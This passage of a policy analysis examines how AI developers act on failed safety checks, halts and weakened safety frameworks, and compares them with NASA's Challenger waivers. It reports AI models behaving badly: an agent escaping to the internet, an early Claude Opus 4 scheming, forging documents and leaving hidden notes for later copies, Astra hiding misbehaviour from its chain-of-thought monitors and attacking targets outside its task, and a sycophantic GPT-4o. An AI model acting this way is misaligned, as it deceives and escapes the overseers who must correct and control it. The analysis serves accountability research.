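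OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, with additional safeguards and no internet access for frontier training. It also began looking for other ways out of its closed environments. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Until then, nobody outside could compare the restart with the promised conditions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. They had studied the system as it was in July, so their findings don't show whether the repairs made in September worked.

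In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system should keep working when other systems fail, and if it breaks down itself, the models stop. This last feature addresses the September failure, when a broken shutdown system left the agent running.

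The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to stop the model. Under the August rule, staff could still spend up to 30 minutes deciding whether an alert is false. For a model that can do a lot of damage in that time, it may be better to pause the job as soon as the alert arrives and then investigate. OpenAI would lose some computing time to false alarms, but a half-hour pause is minor in a training run that lasts weeks.

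### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic followed its written rule more closely with Claude Opus 4 than OpenAI followed its own with Astra. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The company therefore didn't need to settle whether the model was dangerous before adding protections.

In one trial of Anthropic's Opus 4, people planned how to acquire biological weapons, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Anthropic's system card, the technical report it published with the model, gives average scores of 63% for those who used Opus 4 and 25% for those who did not, an improvement by a factor of about 2.5. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models crossed its threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, but it also did not conclude that the model had crossed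 it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its next level of protections, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. Filters checked conversations in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including a requirement for two people to approve certain kinds of access. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, stayed under the earlier protections.

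Anthropic did not need to halt, because the protections were ready when the model was. This is how if-then commitments should work, and it supports the argument that a rule written in advance helps a company plan, since Anthropic had known for more than a year and a half roughly what it would have to build. The case also shows the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the developer, because an inconclusive result had a definite consequence. Anthropic has since replaced this policy with the more flexible one.

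No such rule applied to a second check on Opus 4. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised against releasing it either to the public or inside the company. Apollo had found that the model schemed and deceived very often in situations where deception would help it reach a goal. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

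Anthropic published this advice in its system card. It had found similar behaviour in its own tests and linked much of it to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions. It changed the model's training and released a later version. Anthropic was confident that the problem was now much smaller, but it did not formally repeat Apollo's tests on the later model.

Anthropic did not ignore Apollo's advice by releasing a different version, because a bad result on an unfinished model is a reason to fix it. The weakness was in the retest, which would have been most convincing if Apollo had repeated the test that the early version failed, using new scenarios. Anthropic's internal tests provide some evidence, but Anthropic wanted to release the model. Its policy did not require Apollo's agreement and set no threshold for deception that the early version could have crossed.

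### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

In August 2026, while OpenAI was holding back work on Astra, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases or limiting them to selected partners, "but neither is stopping". Two weeks later, Anthropic had paused some of its training after AI agents hacked outside systems (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

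On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two larger steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It would also delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January.

The hold on releases is the response to a failed check, because Anthropic had judged its safeguards too weak for models of that strength. Under its general rule, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing, so the rule did not require a hold. The hold ends when the filters are better, so outsiders can judge the decision to end it only if Anthropic publishes how well the filters must work and who will test them.

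The training delay is different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, and smaller-scale research continued. Such a precaution can prevent a failure, and it is easier to plan than an emergency halt because the company chooses the timing. But Anthropic has no specific fault to repair before it restarts, and the delay could end in January whether or not the improvements are finished.

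The delay may have little effect on the overall pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks of security work could still make the next model harder to steal. The length of a halt is therefore a poor measure of how much it reduces risk.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

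Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each capability threshold. A model that reaches it is not yet dangerous enough to require the full protections, but a later version soon might be. The alert threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Google concluded in its report that the model was still below the capability threshold, but that a revised version might cross it within a few months. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem, reached the early warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

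Google DeepMind's framework set out the next steps only in general terms. The company had to assess how close the model was to the capability threshold, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan. If the available protections weren't enough, the plan "may" include halting release or development. After the cyber warning, Google DeepMind reported that it was putting a response plan in place and had sped up its work on protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro remained available, and Google also released Deep Think with additional safeguards.

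This was a reasonable response to a warning, and a halt would have been excessive for models that Google believed were, or might be, still below the threshold. But an early warning helps only if the protections are ready by the time the next model needs them. The framework sets no deadline for completing the protections and doesn't prevent Google from releasing a stronger model before they are ready. A firmer rule could let the current model stay on sale but prohibit the release of a more capable one until the protections for the next threshold had passed their tests.

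### Comparing the cases

| Case | Finding | Written rule | Action | Time | Evidence for restart or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Could not rule out dangerous help with weapons | Act as if the model had crossed the threshold | Released with stronger protections | Protections ready at release | Tests of the protections |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Frequent deception | None that required following outside advice | Changed the training and released a later version | Not published | Internal tests, without a repeat of Apollo's |
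| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Reached an early warning level for cyberattacks | Assess the risk and prepare a response plan | Sped up work on protections; model stayed available | No deadline | No halt to end |
| Astra, 2026 | Could not rule out Critical cyber ability, then confirmed it | Halt development until safeguards are specified | Paused some work and delayed the release | 21 days to restarting the largest run, 27 to release | OpenAI's tests, monitoring and limited access |
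| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Less honest and more likely to exceed its permissions | None that clearly applied | Cancelled the release | Permanent | None, since OpenAI dropped the model |
| OpenAI training stop, 2026 | Agent reached the internet | Pause the activity unless staff clear the alert within 30 minutes | Stopped training and internal use of its most capable models | More than 2 hours to stop the agent, 11 days to restart | Repair, more red teaming and no internet access |
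| Anthropic's release hold, 2026 | Misuse filters not good enough | Publish an analysis and consider a pause | Held back general release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better filters |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | No failed check | None | Delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Improvements to security and alignment |

The cases in this table give some support for discretion. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped its frontier training, and Anthropic held back its new models, though no rule clearly required any of these steps. A rigid rule written in 2025 might have covered weapons but missed the honesty problem.

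Critics can answer that a company is free to drop any protection it gave voluntarily. OpenAI took the most generous reading of its strictest written promise, the one about Critical models. The larger voluntary steps also came in a year when attacks by AI agents had made the news and politicians were watching. Nobody knows whether the companies would do the same with less public and political attention, or with a rival about to overtake them.

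In each case the developer judged its own repair, and no outsider had to approve it. Boeing, by contrast, needed outside approval to return the 737 MAX to service. Both sides should be able to agree to have someone outside the project check the evidence before a restart, since the developer could still decide when to halt.

### The cases that developers choose to publish

These cases are a poor guide to how often developers act on failed checks, because the developers disclosed most of them. A company has much more reason to announce that it paused a model for safety, which makes it look responsible, than to announce that a model failed a test and it did nothing in response.

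Suppose a company has 20 serious failed checks in a year. It halts work after ten of them and carries on after the other ten. If it publishes eight of the halts and one of the other cases, it will appear to have halted work in eight cases out of nine, or 89%, when the true figure is 50%. Publishing more halts would not correct this, because most of the unpublished cases are ones where the company carried on.

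The same selection affects the details companies publish. They often describe a halt after they have decided how to end it, when they can present the delay and the repair together. OpenAI, for example, reported the two-week pause of late July on 18 August. A halt that managers abandoned after two days because it was too expensive might never become public. The published cases also come from only three companies, and the companies that publish most about their tests may take failures most seriously.

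Selection can also make a company look worse than a complete record might, because outsiders are more likely to notice a failure that reaches their own systems than one that the company catches early and fixes quietly. For example, Transluce, an independent research organisation, reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, the same weekend as the escape that OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI had not answered questions about this when Kahn's article appeared.

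The published cases still show what effect, if any, a particular rule had, since anyone can compare OpenAI's actions in August with the text of its framework. Measuring how often rules work would require a list of every failed check, including those that had no consequence. Large developers already send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If they also had to report the number of failed checks and what followed each one, the state could calculate how often the rules work.

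## Failed checks that were overridden or led to nothing

A complete list of failed checks would include those after which the work went ahead. An official may formally waive the rule, the people in charge may hear a warning but trust other evidence more, or a finding may be worrying but no rule ties any consequence to it. These cases need different remedies. For example, limits on waivers would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025, because it had no rule to waive.

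### The Space Shuttle's launch constraint

NASA's Space Shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, one as a backup for the other. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to reach the rings, but by early 1985 it had damaged them on several flights.

In June 1985 engineers took apart a joint near the nozzle of a space shuttle booster that had flown in April. The main sealing ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, almost twice the 0.090-inch maximum Thiokol had calculated. The backup ring had held but had also eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and a Marshall committee then placed a "launch constraint" on all later flights, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential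 Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint stayed in force until someone had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. The rule was reasonable and put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. But Mulloy could waive the constraint, and he did so for six flights in a row. Inspectors found eroded seals in the nozzle joints after four of them.

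Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint required him to "address the observations" before each launch, which meant presenting data on whether the latest damage fell within past experience. But Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, understood it to mean that nobody could launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control.

NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to more senior managers. The Rogers Commission found that the officials responsible for launching Challenger in January 1986 did not know about the constraint or the six waivers.

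In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close old problems in the tracking system, including this one, although Thiokol was still looking for a repair. When the Commission's chairman asked Russell why he had proposed closing it, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the proposal, but staff mistakenly marked the problem closed on 23 January. Challenger launched five days later with no waiver on record, because the system no longer showed a problem that needed one. It broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

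The constraint might not have prevented the accident even if Mulloy had enforced it. It was imposed after damage to a nozzle joint, but Challenger's fatal leak was in a joint between two booster segments. Marshall thought that testing the nozzle seals at higher pressure before each flight would cure the nozzle problem. If NASA had accepted that cure, it could have lifted the constraint and launched anyway.

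Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that Mulloy relied on similar calculations for both kinds of joint. A result that discredited the calculation for one should have made him doubt the calculation for the other. The pressure test, meant as a remedy, could also blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. After Marshall raised the test pressure, the share of flights with damage to the nozzle seals rose from 56% to 88%.

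### How exceptions came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan published the best-known explanation of these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which came out on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, as Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people in an organisation gradually accept something they would once have treated as a departure from the standard. In her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. They analysed each case of damage, found a margin of safety and classed the risk as acceptable. The damage they had accepted then became the baseline for judging the next case.

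The original design allowed no erosion of the sealing rings. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two joints, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Based on this margin of about 5%, Marshall recorded that the damage did not constrain future launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this way of deciding "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard a little more.

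The Commission blamed the managers more directly. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, later criticised Vaughan for using culture to explain what he thought power explained better. In his view, managers who wanted to launch had overruled engineers who did not.

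Good evidence supports Perrow's criticism, because some people never came to see the damage as normal. In 1979 a Marshall memo called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" He later told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals.

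Vaughan's account still explains why even a determined critic of the launch had been judging new damage by comparing it with old damage, which Perrow's does not. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued against launching Challenger in the cold, told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had".

The two explanations call for different precautions. Conscientious people whose standards are drifting need a fixed limit and a count of past exceptions. Where managers can overrule engineers, the power to grant waivers needs to belong to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. NASA took neither precaution. Mulloy helped impose the constraint, waived it himself, and was responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. The Rogers Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative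 to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model did well in automated tests before launch and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the experts who test each model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process included no test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions and launched the model.

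OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said launching the update was "the wrong call", and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also concludes that the company released it too early. In OpenAI's defence, the testers' vague feeling was weak evidence. The company doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had doubts about half of all updates, letting any doubt block a launch would have stopped many good ones.

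But the favourable evidence was weaker than it looked. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. Its user trials also measured these ratings, among other things. Because the model had learned to win approval, its high ratings were poor evidence that it was good for people. The testers were judging something other than user approval, so their doubts deserved more weight than their vagueness suggested. Before reassuring data is allowed to outweigh a warning, someone should ask whether that data could have revealed the suspected fault.

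OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked launches. The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if user trials looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned early trials with volunteers for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

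This was an improvement, but OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object, how serious their objections must be, or who decides when they disagree. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over dishonesty with users, which is the kind of decision it had promised. But the promise was vague enough that the company could probably have released the model without clearly breaking it.

### Astra's reduced monitorability

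When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it also published evidence that one of its safeguards had become less effective. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by checking a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much this reasoning reveals about misbehaviour, compared with earlier models. Monitors that could also see the model's actions generally did worse than they had with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

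No published rule required OpenAI to act on the finding about Astra's monitorability. The system card sets no minimum level of monitorability for release, so strictly speaking Astra had not failed a check. The launch review did not have to decide what to do about the finding, much as the FAA's review did not have to decide what to do about its forecast of 15 crashes of the 737 MAX.

OpenAI argued in its defence that its other alignment results had improved. It regards a model's own good behaviour as the main protection against misalignment, and monitoring as an additional layer. In deliberately difficult office tasks with OpenAI's usual instructions, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 3% of tests, compared with 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the worrying evidence about monitoring came from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade the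 monitors. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. A company can reasonably prefer a well-behaved model that is hard to monitor over a badly behaved one that is easy to monitor, if those are the options.

OpenAI needs good monitoring to tell whether a model behaves well because it has good aims or because it has noticed the test, and the model's reasoning is one of the few places where the difference might show. Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

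The other alignment results were also mixed. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so the institute could not tell how it would behave in a real network.

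In the system card, OpenAI commits not to accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. At the launch, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence", according to Transformer.

Withholding scaling would be a serious halt, but neither statement specifies how much worse monitoring would have to get before OpenAI acted. Transformer called the release irresponsible and asked what the limit could be if Astra had not already reached it. The exception for new methods is sensible if they work, but OpenAI decides whether they do.

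Without a fixed limit, OpenAI's next model may only need to compare well with Astra, and each further decline might look tolerable beside the one before, as each damaged O-ring did. But OpenAI was much more open than NASA's booster managers. It listed the decline among the seven most important facts about the launch, so anyone can compare the next model's results with Astra's.

### The GPT-4 test in India

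People can also avoid a failed check by skipping the review that might produce one. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India, reportedly before a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI had approved the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this in a New York Times article that The Lowdown Blog (2024) reposted. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that the test had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site that summarised a New Yorker investigation.

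Microsoft confirmed which model it used. The evidence that approval was missing comes from Kokotajlo's account and the New Yorker's reporting, which agree. The board's response is less certain. Kokotajlo said he had been told that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the episode was one of the concerns that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

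If these accounts are right, the safety board had no failed check to act on and no waiver to examine. Mulloy's waivers were bad decisions, but the Commission could at least question him about them.

### Telling a justified exception from an evasion

Some exceptions are justified, such as running a halted model to test a repair. Outsiders can judge this more easily if there is a named decision-maker, written reasons, an expiry date and a record of earlier exceptions. If any of these is missing, it is harder to tell an honest mistake from an evasion, but that doesn't prove bad faith. OpenAI's staff, for example, seem to have honestly believed the user data on GPT-4o.

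OpenAI wrote "we decided" in its account of the GPT-4o launch without naming anyone, so outsiders don't know whom to question. Mulloy's waivers show that naming the decision-maker is not enough. That person should also be able to refuse without missing a deadline of their own.

Written reasons are most useful if they include a prediction that could prove wrong. Thiokol had calculated the maximum erosion to expect, and the damage found in June 1985 far exceeded it. The senior review before the next flight covered that damage but not how far it exceeded the prediction. If the earlier decisions to fly had lapsed automatically once the prediction failed, the managers would have needed a new argument for flying.

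Each Shuttle waiver covered a single flight, so in effect it had an expiry date, but Mulloy issued another one each time. An expiry date therefore needs a condition for renewal, such as new evidence or approval from someone more senior. If NASA had required headquarters to approve every third waiver in a row, headquarters would have had to consider the seals by early October 1985, almost four months before the accident. Even that might not have been enough, because the Shuttle kept flying after headquarters heard a detailed briefing on the seals in August. The Commission thought that briefing should have led to repairs before the next flight.

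A record of exceptions should also include the cases where nothing went wrong. Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F. The night before, managers had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. The full record showed damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer.

An AI developer would similarly need to record every time it ran a check, not just the waivers. Ten waivers might be ordinary exceptions if the company ran the check 1,000 times, but if it ran the check only 12 times, they would mean that the check had stopped the work twice at most. The central record of waivers that memorandum M-25-21 requires of US federal agencies would be more informative if it also included passes.

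## Standards that were changed before or after they applied

A developer that changes its standard doesn't need a waiver, because a model that would have failed the old standard may pass the new one. Many such changes fix a problem with the standard, such as a test that has become too easy to distinguish between strong models or a threshold that turns out to describe a harmless ability. But a company can also lower a standard because it is about to miss it, and its announcement may look much the same.

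Old versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks are still online, so anyone can compare the texts.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes back to September 2023. The table lists the changes most relevant to failed checks.

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Commits Anthropic to pause if its protections fall behind its models |
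| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces preset tests with a written argument that the model is far enough below each threshold |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; adds Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the automated-research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
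| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the automated-research threshold |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in October 2024, changed what counted as a failed check. A model that crossed the 2023 policy's threshold for self-replication now only had to undergo more testing while Anthropic sped up its preparations, because the company no longer thought this ability called for stronger protections. Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance, because its best tests changed so often that it found prior board approval impractical.

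On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted to several lapses under the old version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. It explained that the short interval had made its teams prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality. This is plausible, even though doubling the interval looks generous after a three-day delay. Anthropic had also designed some tests without the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power. It removed the sixfold figure from the policy because it couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

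*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces a less visible change, concerning rivals, through the footnotes. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This greatly weakened the commitment to pause, 16 months before Anthropic dropped it. The version 2.0 change log, which covers "the most notable changes", omits this change.

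### Eight days before the security standard applied

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. These include a security standard that specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing the model's weights.

Until May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It took effect on 14 May, and Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May.

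Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people getting help with biological or chemical weapons from a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that few employees would be capable of stealing the model, so they added little to the risk.

This argument's weak point is that one theft could be enough. If an insider copied and published the weights, everyone would have access to a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that the way it could fix a jailbreak. Theft may still be the smaller risk, but Anthropic's note contains no estimate of either.

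The timing also counts against the change, because Anthropic must have been close to deciding how to release Opus 4 when it amended the standard. It may have considered insiders carefully only when it had to build the controls, which is common in engineering. It may also have found that it couldn't meet the old wording in time. Anthropic could have settled the question by saying publicly whether its controls also met the old standard.

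### Dropping the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed this language and separated what the company planned to do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Williams and Freund credit the rewrite to Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in his Carnegie Endowment primer. Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version.

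In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
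- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to require protections, but politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **The later standards might be impossible for one company to meet.** The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

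Unclear results are a weak reason to drop a commitment to pause. Anthropic's old policy already handled them by treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold, and this worked for Opus 4. Anthropic's main complaint was that its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act.

The third reason matters more. A company that cannot meet a standard by itself would have to pause indefinitely while its rivals continued. Anthropic considered defining the later standards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to stop.

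Anthropic also argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe. Suppose five similar developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from five points to four. The pause would increase the total only if it added more than one point to the risk from the other four. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to less careful companies, or if the industry lost the careful developer's safety research. Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate these effects, and the company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

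### What critics and defenders made of it

The critics' best reply is that a pause affects more than one company's models. A leading developer that stopped work because it thought its model was too dangerous would be acting against its own commercial interests, which would make its warning credible and might move governments to act. Williams and Freund doubt that a company would have the same effect by publishing a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable while still defending the release.

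They were also concerned that some people now trust Anthropic's promises less, because many had understood the commitment to pause as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. They worried that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might drop their own commitments without adopting its new reports. They also thought that if only regulation can solve the problem of careless rivals, Anthropic should be doing more to get regulation passed.

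The rewrite also removed some future protections. Anthropic had committed to security against theft by state-level attackers at a later threshold, but the rewrite turned this commitment into a recommendation for the industry. The policy also stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic didn't explain why.

Williams and Freund still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. Anthropic had not weakened any protection already in place. Its Risk Reports would cover some models used only inside the company and explain its decisions to proceed, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. It would also publish a list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and report publicly on its progress. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them.

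They mainly argue that Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception for rivals, or drop it openly. They prefer the last because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

But the new policy creates the same temptation, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by comparing its models with those of its rivals, as long as its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the report. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and required the same approval for any exception. It would have been just as honest about competition, and it would have had to announce each exception.

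Anthropic later paused some training in the summer of 2026 and held back new models that November, so it was still willing to stop without a commitment. But it chose the terms of those halts itself, and ending them early would break no known promise.

### A threshold that moved as models approached it

Version 3.0 also replaced a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to show its models had not crossed. Under the previous version, a model crossed it if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who worked only remotely. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

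On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming "increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 took effect 14 days later. Its new threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is much harder than doing a junior researcher's job. Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case, though it recommended that the industry make a similar "strong argument".

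Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risks for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. The new Risk Reports continued this kind of analysis, so readers still got much of the information. But Anthropic dropped the rule that would have required it to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

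Anthropic has since adjusted the new threshold twice. In April 2026 it specified that it meant a doubling in the overall rate of progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools and the tools only restored the old rate, even though AI would then be responsible for half the progress. Its reason is that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and a steady rate may well stay steady. This is a reasonable definition, but it means that a lab could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

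Not every revision has made the policy looser. Version 3.0's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowered this to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which is stricter. But version 3.3 also required that the model be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, while version 3.0 required only that it provide significant help. Whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross depends on the model.

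### Replacing a test with people's judgement

A company can also keep the same threshold but change how it measures whether a model has reached it. This attracts less attention because the policy's wording may stay the same.

Anthropic's first safety policy listed placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, but the company used different tasks in a later round of tests in 2024. It admitted that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, but argued that the new tasks better measured the intended standard, which was work that would take an expert two to eight hours. It then changed the policy to allow such replacements.

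By 2026, personal opinion sometimes replaced the original standard. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead. None of the 16 people surveyed thought that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

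There is a good case for asking them, because they used the model every day on the kind of work the threshold described and might notice weaknesses that a short test would miss. Anthropic would have learned nothing from keeping a test that every new model passes. The company also conceded that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like" and offered the sabotage report as a second source of evidence.

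But 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, the result would be compatible with about 17% of staff believing the opposite (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and no outsider could rerun the survey. An expert panel from outside the company, with a written question and a pass mark set before the model existed, would have avoided most of these problems.

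### OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It graded each as Low, Medium, High or Critical.

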